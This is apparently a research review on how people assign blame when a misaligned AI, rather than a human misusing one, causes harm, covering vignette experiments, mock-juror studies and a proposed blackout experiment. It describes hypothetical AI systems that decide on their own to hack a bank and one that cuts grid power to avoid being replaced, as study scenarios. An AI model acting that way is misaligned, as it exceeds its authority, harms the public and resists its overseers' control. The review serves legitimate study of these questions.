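Participants rated Henry and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the theft, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the theft would have been without Henry and without the AI. The first experiment used only a medium-agency story, and participants blamed the AI more than Henry. The third experiment, with 160 recruits, reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

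| What happened | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders Henry to hack | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and Henry chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI 27 points more when it chose the crime than when it obeyed an order, although the bank lost the same amount of money. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Hidalgo's model, in which people judge machines by outcomes alone. Participants seem to have cared who decided on the crime, even when it was a machine.

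Carro and Lagnado had expected blame to keep rising with agency, but the high-agency AI, which also chose the goal, received almost the same blame score as the medium-agency one. With about 55 people per version, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest rise. The high-agency story is also a little muddled, because the AI starts seeking money only after Henry talks about needing some. The AI in the blackout story, which cuts the power to avoid being replaced, would be a clearer case of a system with its own goal.

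Henry's average blame score of 49 in the high-agency story looks strange, since all he did was talk about his plans. But individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 35 on a 100-point scale. Evidently, some people thought Henry deserved little blame while others thought he deserved a great deal.

### The same crime by a person

A misaligned AI probably attracts less blame than a person who misuses one, but the difference could be small. There are two ways to compare them, and they give different gaps. In the comparison closest to the question about terrorists, the user who orders the hacking has an average blame rating of 87, and the AI that chooses to hack has 74. That 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

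The gap is larger when the human and the AI commit the same act. A human who turns a harmless request into a bank theft scores 94, and an AI that does so scores 74. For hacking under orders, the human scores 87 and the AI 47. Following orders therefore excuses the AI much more than the human, and the gap halves from 40 points to 20 when the hacker makes the decision. It is unknown whether the gap would halve again if the hacker also chose the goal, because Carro and Lagnado did not write a reversed version of the high-agency story.

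The researchers think perceived autonomy explains the pattern. An AI that receives an order seems compelled to carry it out, whereas a person could have refused, so the person's compliance suggests that he shared the criminal aim. They connect this to the culpable control model. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not ask participants how much control the AI seemed to have. People may instead have held back from blaming the AI because it seemed pointless to blame a machine, or because they doubted that it had a mind.

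Participants also agreed much less about how much to blame the AI. When Henry chose to hack, the standard deviation of his blame score was only 11, so nearly everyone thought he was very blameworthy. When the AI made the same choice, the standard deviation was 28. With an average of 74 and that much spread, many participants must have given the AI close to full blame, while a sizeable minority gave it much less. If officials are as divided as these participants, the reaction to a misaligned AI will depend heavily on which official is in charge.

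### When a careless developer enters the story

Most real incidents involve the company that developed the AI, so the fourth experiment added a developer to both stories. In the misuse story, the developer released the system to stay ahead of competitors even though its own tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks. In the misalignment story, the developer skipped tests that might have predicted the failure, and Henry left the AI running while he went grocery shopping.

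In the misuse story, participants gave Henry 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In the misalignment story, they gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and Henry 36. One sentence in the paper's discussion appears to imply that participants blamed the AI more than the developer in the misalignment story, but in the detailed tables the developer's score is 14 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

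So the AI is the main culprit only when the story contains no negligent company. But adding the developer did not significantly lower the AI's blame score compared with the second experiment. Instead, Henry's blame in the misalignment story fell from 50 to 36, even though he had now also neglected to supervise the system. That drop only just reached statistical significance.

Knowing about the danger did not make the developer look worse. The developer scored 78 after ignoring its own test results and 82 after failing to run the tests, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the two scores come from different stories, and a deliberate criminal in one of them may have drawn attention away from the developer.

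In the misuse story, participants blamed Henry, who had a criminal purpose, the most, even though they considered him the easiest to replace. They rated the chance that the theft would have happened without him at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 without the AI and 29 without the developer. Perhaps they thought that someone else would soon have exploited such a dangerous system. A terrorist with an AI model might likewise attract the most blame, even if people considered him the easiest to replace.

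### Taking the AI apart

People may find it harder to see a culprit when an AI agent is described only as a collection of parts, as it might be in a technical briefing. For the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado again recruited 160 people. They divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the theft, and an "agentic tool", which stole the login details and moved the money.

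When Henry ordered the theft, he scored 93 for blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50. When he only asked for money, he scored 28, the language model 70 and the tool 79. The language model and the tool averaged about 75 in the second case, almost exactly what the undivided AI scored in the second experiment, so naming the components did not reduce the blame. The tool, which carried out the theft, received somewhat more blame than the language model, which planned it.

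Carro and Lagnado report that dividing the AI into two parts lowered its score for causal responsibility from 79.5 to 68.7. But they describe the divided AI's score as the average of its two parts, and 68.7 is the score for the language model alone. The average is 73.5, which makes the fall about 6 points instead of 11. A fall of that size could easily be due to chance in samples like these.

The clearer change was in Henry's blame, which fell from 50 to 28. Participants could give everyone as much blame as they liked, so they did not have to blame him less. Adding parts to the machine reduced his blame more than adding a careless developer had. A person who accidentally sets off a disaster may therefore seem less guilty when the technology is described in more detail.

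### What a bank theft leaves out

The online participants, from the United Kingdom and the United States, judged the same kind of crime, in which nobody died, and the result may not hold for other harms. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. A third found fairly similar blame for a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. The 20-point gap between Henry and the AI should not serve as a general estimate of how much more leniently people judge machines.

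Participants were also told as fact something a real investigation would struggle to establish, that the AI "took the initiative" and decided autonomously to hack. After an actual blackout, the company might deny this, engineers might disagree about the logs, and months could pass before anyone knew whether the AI had chosen to cut the power. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the stories still leave some ambiguity. They assumed that whoever did the hacking intended it, but a participant might have imagined that Henry was testing the system's security, or that the AI suspected a test.

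The main limitation is that participants never rated how bad the theft was. They all read that it had cost millions of dollars. The results weaken the premise that people do not see a misaligned AI as a culprit, but they leave open whether people think it does less damage than a person who misuses one.

If blame did inflate perceived damage, a rough calculation suggests that it would do so only slightly less for a misaligned AI than for a human misuser. Suppose a human misuser produces the 79 per cent overestimate from the water experiment, and that overestimates rise in proportion to blame. The misaligned AI, with 74 points of blame to the misuser's 87, would then produce an overestimate of about 67 per cent. People would put the losses at about $4,780 instead of $5,120, a difference of 7 per cent, which would be far too little to explain serious neglect of misalignment.

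But nobody knows whether perceived damage is proportional to blame. Joo found that people held an AI more responsible when it had a name and a hobby, but found no significant difference in how much harm they perceived. If only malice inflates perceived damage, and people see no malice in the AI, they would estimate its damage correctly and the gap would be much wider than 7 per cent.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment with about 740 people in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), although it did not compare an AI with a human culprit or give people a fixed loss to judge. Describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived harm, but explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in answers and had no effect on a separate measure of caution about AI. Describing the AI as sentient did not change perceived harm but slightly reduced caution. People's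 views about harm and about what to do can therefore change independently, so a good experiment has to measure both.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would keep the damage the same, change the cause, and measure both how much damage people see and how much they would spend to prevent it. The three-day blackout would serve well. Each participant would read one of five versions, in which the power fails because of:

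- a terrorist who directs an AI model to attack the grid and wants people to die
- an extortionist who directs the same model to attack the grid for ransom and is indifferent to the deaths
- a misaligned AI that shuts down the grid to avoid replacement
- an operator who makes a careless mistake
- an ice storm

The extortionist is human but does not wish to kill, so this case helps show which of those two traits makes a blackout seem worse. If people see as little damage from the extortionist as from the AI, the difference comes from the wish to kill. It comes from the culprit being human if the extortionist's blackout seems as bad as the terrorist's and the AI's seems less bad.

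Because the operator and the storm appeared in separate versions, researchers could distinguish the effect of intent from the effect of any human involvement, which they could not do in the water experiment.

Every version should include an AI company with the same record of careful testing. Otherwise, participants might blame a careless developer when the AI causes the blackout, as participants did in Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, and researchers couldn't tell whether they were reacting to the AI or to its maker. In the operator and storm versions, the company's system would be running normally when the power failed.

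After reading the story, participants would add up a list of costs, as in the water experiment, which listed seven. They would again be paid for accuracy and given a separate space for penalties. Some would see one household's losses, totalling about $3,000, and others the whole region's, totalling $2 billion. Comparing the two groups would show whether people overestimate by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. Because each list has a correct total, the results would also show whether people exaggerate the terrorist's damage or underestimate the AI's.

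According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Budgets and Biases*, the employees in the story used in Ames and Fiske's pay-cut experiment never learned that the chief executive had made a bad investment. Knowing that someone had meant to hurt them therefore could not add to their suffering. The blackout's victims should likewise never learn its cause.

Participants would then divide $100 million between preventing another blackout with the same cause and an unrelated project, such as flood defences. Beforehand, the researchers would tell a random half of them the correct total for the damage. This could show whether perceived damage causes people to spend more, which Ames and Fiske's mediation analysis could not separate from correlation. If people give more money to stop terrorists because they overestimate the damage terrorists do, learning the correct figure should reduce the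 extra amount they give. If it makes no difference, they are spending more for some other reason, such as outrage.

A word such as "terrorist" suggests more than intent. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) warns that when researchers change one detail of a scenario, participants revise their beliefs about other details too. For example, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is. Similarly, participants who read about a terrorist may expect more attacks, while those who read about a storm may expect no similar disaster for a decade.

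The stories should therefore all give the same chance of another such blackout, say one in 100 each year, and state that spending the same amount of money would reduce that chance equally. Participants may not believe this, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how likely they think another blackout is. Questions about intention and blame should also come at the end, because asking how guilty a machine is may suggest to participants that a machine can be guilty.

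The wording of the AI's story probably matters less than these assumptions. Besides their own result, Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which wording had no overall effect on judgments of AI products. Still, the story should avoid "rogue" and say only what the system did. Participants should also take a comprehension test like the one Hou and colleagues used, which excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right.

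### How many people, and which results?

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For a standard test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each version is approximately:

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Carro and Lagnado planned for a *d* of 0.5, which requires about 64 people per version. The 7 per cent difference in the rough calculation above would be much harder to detect. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of half the average, *d* would be about 0.135, and each version would need about 860 people, or 4,300 in total.

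The researchers should also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Ten per cent would be a reasonable limit. If people divided a $100 million budget between two equal threats in proportion to perceived damage, overestimating one threat by 10 per cent would move only about $2.4 million.

| Estimated damage | Spending on prevention | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for the terrorist than for the AI | Higher for the terrorist, but less so once people know the correct total | Supports the claim |
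| Higher for the terrorist than for the AI | The same | People magnify the terrorist's harm, but it doesn't affect budgets |
| The same for the terrorist and the AI, and higher than for the operator and the storm | The same for the terrorist and the AI | Refutes the claim, because people magnify the AI's harm too |
| The same for every cause | Higher for the terrorist | People favour stopping terrorists, but not because the damage seems greater |
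| The same for the terrorist, the AI and the operator, and higher than for the storm | Any pattern | A human or artificial cause matters, not intent |

If damage estimates were the same for every cause and the terrorist case still received more money, officials might be neglecting misalignment, but better estimates would not fix that.

The experiment also needs a version about future threats, because officials usually make decisions about a threat before anything has happened. Another group could read the same five stories as forecasts for 2030, without a list of costs, and estimate the damage themselves. These estimates would have no correct answer, so the researchers could only compare them across causes. If the terrorist's damage were rated further above the AI's in the forecasts than when participants added up listed costs, the familiarity of terrorism might be the reason.

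An experiment on the public could show whether people magnify a terrorist's harm more than an AI's, but finding out whether officials do would require officials, who are much harder to recruit. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023, so researchers can reach them, but it also notes that studies of political elites are relatively rare. With 64 officials per version, the experiment would need 320 officials and would detect only fairly large differences. A more practical experiment would keep only the terrorist, misaligned AI and storm versions, and would need 192.

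## Who gets the blame that an AI cannot bear?

An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, convict it or make it pay damages. People who blame one anyway must redirect that blame to a human or a company, or leave it without a target. Mock jurors in a 2026 experiment often put some of the blame on the user or the victim rather than all of it on the company behind the AI. The developer is the obvious culprit to substitute for a terrorist, because courts can punish it. But developers are usually negligent rather than malicious, and only indirect evidence suggests that negligence makes damage seem larger.

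### A wish to punish and nothing to punish

A legal person, such as a human or a company, can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI is not a legal person in American tort law, which covers civil wrongs, so courts must trace responsibility for its actions to a human or a company, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

Many people still want to punish machines. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about a harmful act in medicine or war by a human, an AI program or a robot. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for machines. Yet respondents doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to compensate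 anyone.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that when an autonomous machine causes the harm, there may be no such person. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. Compensation is easier to arrange, because lawmakers can make companies pay without proof of fault (strict liability) or set up an insurance fund. Punishment requires someone who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it, and Danaher thinks ordinary negligence is not enough. The machine lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. Its makers may not have foreseen what it would learn to do, and each member of a large team bears too small a share of any remaining fault to match the harm.

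Danaher fears that people will then punish scapegoats, or lose faith in courts that punish nobody. His argument is strongest for harms that no one could have predicted. It is weaker for misalignment, because AI companies' own researchers, including Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, have described how a misaligned system could cause serious harm. A developer that knows of such a danger and takes an unjustified risk is reckless, and Danaher accepts recklessness as grounds for punishment.

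The responsibility gap may also seem smaller to the public than to philosophers. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story about a war crime, in which a general sends out an aircraft and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was a human in one version and an AI in the other. People were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with it.

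Danaher would call this self-deception. He compares it to Basil Fawlty thrashing his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. Manufacturers could also benefit from this self-deception by designing machines that draw blame away from them.

### The person nearest the controls

Blame can also fall on whoever was operating the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the reputation of the technology.

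In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's own emergency braking was disabled in self-driving mode. The local police chief still said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

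Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they show that it happens but not how often. A counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault.

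A blackout caused by the utility's AI would look more like Three Mile Island. Control room staff would watch it happen, and it would be in the news within minutes. Long before engineers worked out why the system had cut the power, journalists could be asking why nobody had overridden it. If officials then recorded the blackout as operator error, they would learn nothing from it about misalignment.

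### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment that directly tested who people blame when an AI can't bear the blame. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four stories. In every story, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used an AI and the company that developed and ran it.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice and posts recordings in which she seems to have been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays without calling her.
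- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor first.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website, and it deletes another business's records from a shared server without asking.

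Nobody on trial meant any harm in any of the stories. The only villain is the scammer, whom the police never find.

The participants first learned a simplified legal test, under which a party is at fault if it took less than reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed an attention check on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. They blamed the AI in about a quarter of their judgments of individual stories, most often for the leaked manuscript (40 per cent) and the data loss (37 per cent), where the AI had plainly contributed to the harm.

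Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an AI bank robber a higher blame score than these, 74 out of 100, but they could blame everyone as much as they liked, and the AI had committed a crime. The mock jurors who thought that the AI systems they used could plan or feel were at most slightly more willing to blame the AI in the story.

In the second phase, the researchers told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript now disagreed:

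| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, after | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Juror B, after | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Juror C, after | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

Juror A transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B scaled the other three shares up proportionally to total 100 per cent, so the victim's 10 per cent became 10 ÷ 0.85, or about 12. Juror C gave the victim and the user much larger shares and reduced the company's. Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of fault, the victim could recover $90,000 from Juror A's verdict but only $75,000 from Juror C's.

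Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to someone other than the company. Their estimate of how common it is depends on whether responses like Juror B's count as leakage. If the company should take the AI's entire share, B leaked blame, and so did the participants in 71 of the 97 records where the AI had received blame (73 per cent). If it is fair to scale up everyone's share, B leaked none, and the figure falls to 26 of 95 records (27 per cent), leaving out two in which the AI had received all the fault. The two estimates therefore differ mostly because of disagreement about how much of the AI's share the company should take, not uncertainty about what the jurors did.

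Lawyers could defend either standard. An employer generally takes on the full share of an employee's fault, so someone who thinks of the AI as a kind of employee would expect the company to take on the AI's full share. Someone who thinks of it as a defective product could reach a similar result through strict liability, which the European Union will apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The argument for scaling up is that American courts usually do this when a party at fault is bankrupt.

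The 27 per cent is the safer figure to cite as evidence that people shift blame onto users and victims, because it excludes participants who only made the numbers add up. Even that could be slightly too high, because every participant heard that the AI could not bear fault, which left no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway when asked a second time.

In the third phase, participants saw how much money their verdicts would produce. Some learned a rule with a cliff, such as contributory negligence, under which a victim with even 1 per cent of the fault recovers nothing. Others learned only rules under which payments change gradually. Participants who wanted to help the victim could have adjusted their findings to avoid a cliff, but those who had learned of one crossed it in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. One person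 raised the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the point at which it might have to pay for the user too, and justified this by citing a company promise that was not in the story. Nobody who gave reasons for crossing a cliff mentioned the money.

The third phase is relevant to Ames and Fiske's idea that people distort facts to support a case against a wrongdoer. Participants had an easy way to distort a finding of fault but rarely used it. However, no one in these stories was malicious, so participants may have had little desire to punish.

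For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how jurors would judge an AI that cut the power deliberately. The researchers also had the victims make mistakes, such as ignoring two emails about backups, so that jurors could blame them. Forty people who froze during a blackout made no such mistake. Some of the blame for the AI would probably shift to the utility that used it.

### Does the inventor own the monster?

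A creation that does harm seems to belong more to its maker than one that does good. Stonehouse and Friedman (2026), in *The Moral Standing of Created Agents*, report seven experiments with 2,499 Americans. Most of the experiments used a Frankenstein-like story in which a biologist builds a living creature from human body parts. While she is away, the creature leaves the laboratory and either drowns a dog or saves one from drowning.

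Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon if he had drowned the dog, and they thought she deserved blame for it. They still preferred the statement that she owned him and was to blame when they could choose one saying she was to blame but did not own him, so they weren't calling her the owner merely because they had no other way to blame her. The pattern also held for a vine, a mould, an octopus that lived on land and a cross between a bear and a gorilla.

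This kind of ownership seems to bring more duties than rights. In the last experiment, a circus captures Krugon and profits from displaying him. Participants were more willing to give Eliza a share of the profits when Krugon was kind, although they were less likely to say she owned him.

One explanation, from the culpable control model, is that people wanted to blame Eliza and exaggerated her ownership to justify it. If so, they should also have exaggerated her control over Krugon, but they did not. Nor did they see her as more of an owner when she had hoped for a violent creature and got one than when she had hoped for a peaceful one. Stonehouse and Friedman favour the explanation that calling someone an owner marks them as answerable. But their study had no story in which the creature did neither harm nor good, so good deeds may reduce perceived ownership, rather than harm increasing it.

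The effect did not appear for robots. People may see a robot as a manufactured product that already has an owner, so harm could hardly strengthen that impression. An AI that runs on its developer's servers is probably similar. The finding could matter more for a model that anyone can download and run, because it is less clear whose model that is. If people think of such a model as they did of Krugon, they will call it the developer's once it has hurt someone, but the experiments did not test this.

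### Can a developer replace the terrorist?

People can hold a developer accountable in ways they cannot hold an AI. Investigators can name the company, courts can fine it, and prosecutors can charge its managers. Lima and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and others connected with a harmful machine responsible and thought they deserved punishment. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer more than the AI.

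Yet blaming a company may not satisfy people who want a person punished. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just banks to pay fines. AI companies could be better targets for blame than most companies because their famous chief executives provide the human face that Sunstein's Goldstein effect depends on.

The developer is also a culprit in both kinds of disaster. A company trained the model that the terrorist used, just as a company trained the AI that ran the grid. Public anger at developers could therefore make officials take misalignment more seriously than they otherwise would, but still less seriously than misuse, where there is a terrorist to blame as well as a developer.

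The comparison would be closer if a reckless or greedy developer made damage seem larger, as a malicious person does. The pay-cut experiment can't show whether this happens, because it compared a deliberate act with an honest mistake, and recklessness lies between the two. A developer that skips safety tests to beat a rival might want higher profits, as the deliberate chief executive did. But the chief executive used the loss of pay as a means to those profits, whereas the developer gains nothing from a blackout.

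People often ignore that distinction. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a programme after hearing that it will raise profits and harm the environment. He does not care about the environment either way. Of the participants, 82 per cent thought he had harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23 per cent thought he had helped it intentionally.

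If believing that a harm was intended is enough to make people overestimate the damage, they might somewhat overestimate the damage caused by a developer that put profit before a known danger, as they would with a terrorist. But the chairman in Knobe's study was told that the harm would happen, and a developer usually knows only that it might.

The elk experiment gives more direct support, because losses seemed about as serious when caused by carelessness as when caused by crime. This suggests that a culprit need not be malicious. But the participants were judging seriousness, which can include how wrong the act was, and they were not asked to estimate how many elk were lost.

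A small change to the blackout experiment would test the idea properly. The AI would do the same thing in every version while the developer's conduct varied. The developer might have tested the system carefully, forgotten a test, skipped the test to release the system before a competitor, or seen in its own results that the system resisted replacement and released it anyway. Participants would add up the same list of costs in each version. If their totals rose as the developer's conduct got worse, a reckless company could make the damage from a misaligned AI seem as large as the damage from a terrorist.

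## Do officials judge intended harm as the public does?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials rate a harm caused by AI as more severe when someone intended it. The nearest evidence suggests that officials judge harm much as the public does. Criminal judges rate intentional harm as more severe than accidental harm, and politicians show several other biases at least as strongly as voters do. But a government could prioritise threats with culprits even if nobody in it had this bias, because it already employs thousands of people to catch culprits.

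### Judges and accidents

*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* is the most relevant study, because judges rated how severe a harm was as well as how wrong the act was. It compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys with 64 people who had no legal training, all from Colombia or Argentina. Each person read 24 short stories about property damage, injury or death. The harm was intentional in half the stories and accidental in the other half.

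Judges, attorneys and lay people gave intentional harms similar severity ratings, but the judges and attorneys rated accidental harms as less severe than the lay people did. The researchers take this as a sign that legal expertise reduces bias. But the professionals also had a wider gap between their ratings of intentional and accidental harm, so by that measure they showed more harm magnification than the public.

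The lay people may have overrated the accidents, or the professionals may have underrated them. Ratings on a nine-point scale can't show which, because there is no correct rating to compare them with. In the water experiment, people exaggerated the damage when there was a culprit and were nearly right when there wasn't. Officials who think like these judges might instead play down the damage from a misaligned AI if they see the AI as a system that went wrong by accident.

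Legal training did seem to protect against vivid language. Half the participants read gruesome descriptions of the harm, which made lay people judge the acts more wrong but had no significant effect on the judges or attorneys. An energy minister's advisers might likewise ignore lurid news stories about a blackout and still think the blackout did more damage because a terrorist caused it.

The researchers partly defend the judges, because intentional harm can do extra, "symbolic" damage. If a stranger smashes someone's window on purpose, for example, the victim loses a sense of safety as well as the window. Lawyers may learn to count such losses. The researchers still worry that harm magnification inflates sentences, and they cite earlier work in which judges suppressed their own racial biases when they had a reason to. Warning officials about harm magnification might therefore reduce it.

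### From a worse outcome to a guiltier mind

Judges may also infer intent from damage. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave 36 French judges Knobe's story about the company chairman who cares only about profit. When the chairman's programme harmed the environment, 86 per cent thought he had harmed it intentionally, but only 11 per cent thought he had helped it intentionally when the programme was beneficial. Members of the public had given Knobe similar answers.

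Another 32 judges read about a mayor who approves a new road despite an adviser's warning that it will affect wildlife. The mayor says he doesn't care. In one version, the building work temporarily disturbs the animals, and the judges' average agreement that he intentionally harmed the environment was 3.3 out of 7. In the other, the animals die, and average agreement was 5.2, although the mayor's attitude was the same.

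Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some judges saw no harm in a temporary disturbance, and so no harm that the mayor could have intended. They gave the story to 80 German law students and found a smaller difference, 4.2 compared with 4.95. When they excluded five students who had said that no harm occurred, the difference shrank further and was no longer statistically significant. They then wrote four new stories in which both outcomes were plainly harmful, such as patients losing a tenth of their hearing or all of it. The 194 law students and 200 lay people who took part did not judge the acts significantly more intentional when the outcome was worse.

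This weakens the French result but doesn't overturn it. The participants were law students who barely distinguished the milder harms from the worse ones, rating them 5.4 and 5.7 out of 7 on average across the four stories. A larger contrast, such as one death and forty deaths, might still affect how much intent people see. The small gap is also a reason to distrust harm ratings in general. If people rate outcomes this different less than a third of a point apart, a rating scale is a poor way to test whether officials judge damage correctly.

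Neither study measured whether intent makes damage seem larger, but both bear on the argument's premise that officials do not see a misaligned AI as intending harm. If the French judges are typical, officials would see more intent when an AI caused a blackout that killed forty people than when it only dimmed the lights, so the premise would be least reliable for the worst disasters.

### Are politicians more careful than voters?

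Some political scientists assume that politicians make decisions more strategically than the people who elect them. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested this with sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, 382 of whom completed a task on sunk costs. The legislators filled out electronic surveys during face-to-face interviews, and thousands of citizens answered the same questions, according to the University of Toronto's *This fallacy may explain why U.S. Republicans have made some unpopular decisions*. The questions covered ordinary policy matters such as budgets and government loans.

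The politicians did no better than the citizens, and sometimes did worse. They were far more willing to extend a programme that had already cost a lot, as two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*. They were also more likely to choose whichever policy the question presented as the status quo. Like the citizens, they changed their choices when the wording emphasised losses instead of gains.

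The study covered these familiar biases but not intended harm, so it can't show that politicians exaggerate the damage terrorists do. But it makes it harder to assume that they are too careful to do so. Two of the biases, sunk cost and status quo bias, could also favour work against terrorism without harm magnification. A government that has already spent billions on counterterrorism would have to start much of its work on misaligned AI from scratch.

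In a broader comparison, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes Kertzer's conclusion that many differences in political attitudes come from who the elites are, not from what they know. His results suggest that if the public judges harm as more severe when it is intended, officials probably do too.

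That inference is weaker than it looks. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) removed 23 comparisons that did not really test political decisions and pooled others that were nearly the same. The two groups then differed in 21 of 90 comparisons, or 23 per cent. The larger problem was that few of the experiments had a clear effect on anyone. If a story changes the minds of neither politicians nor voters, the two groups will look alike, even if politicians would react differently from voters to things that do influence voters.

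Only 28 of the experimental treatments clearly affected the public, and elites responded differently to 12 of those, or 43 per cent. Harm magnification does affect the public, at least in Ames and Fiske's experiments, so 43 per cent is a better starting point than Kertzer's 12 per cent. It may be too high, because small studies tend to find clear effects when chance has exaggerated them, and exaggerating the public's response would also widen its gap with the elites' response. The figure also doesn't show which group reacted more strongly, so officials might magnify intended harm either less or more than the public does.

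Holding office doesn't seem to remove self-serving motives, either. In five experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. If people magnify harm because they want to blame someone, officials would avoid doing so only if they had some protection against motivated judgment that these politicians lacked.

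A direct test is feasible. Anton Peez of Goethe University Frankfurt ran a paired experiment on Russia's invasion of Ukraine with 253 US executive staffers, and a sample of that size would be enough for the three-version blackout experiment.

### What surveys have asked officials about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022, and another 504 in 2023, about the effects they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050. It did not ask about misuse and misalignment separately, so it cannot show whether officials worry more about misuse. The table shows some of the harms that many officials expected.

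| Expected effect of AI | Officials who expected it |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Worse data privacy and security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| Greater chance of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| More conflicts and wars | 49% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

None of the questions mentioned either a terrorist using an AI model or an AI system escaping its operators' control. An official who expected worse data security could have been thinking of criminals, careless companies or systems that leak data on their own. The policy questions were just as broad, with 72 per cent supporting rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", which could cover almost any kind of harm.

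The answers do count against an extreme version of the claim, that officials can't take a threat seriously unless someone intends it. Job losses and political polarisation can happen without anyone intending them, and about half the officials or more expected AI to cause each. But the survey did not ask how bad any of these effects would be, and officials could expect a harm without thinking it severe.

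The survey included an experiment, but it was about time, not intent. Before asking about AI's effects up to 2100, the researchers reminded some officials that children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder made no significant difference. If officials neglect misalignment because its harms seem distant, as Sunstein thought Americans did with climate change, a brief reminder like this may not be enough to correct it.

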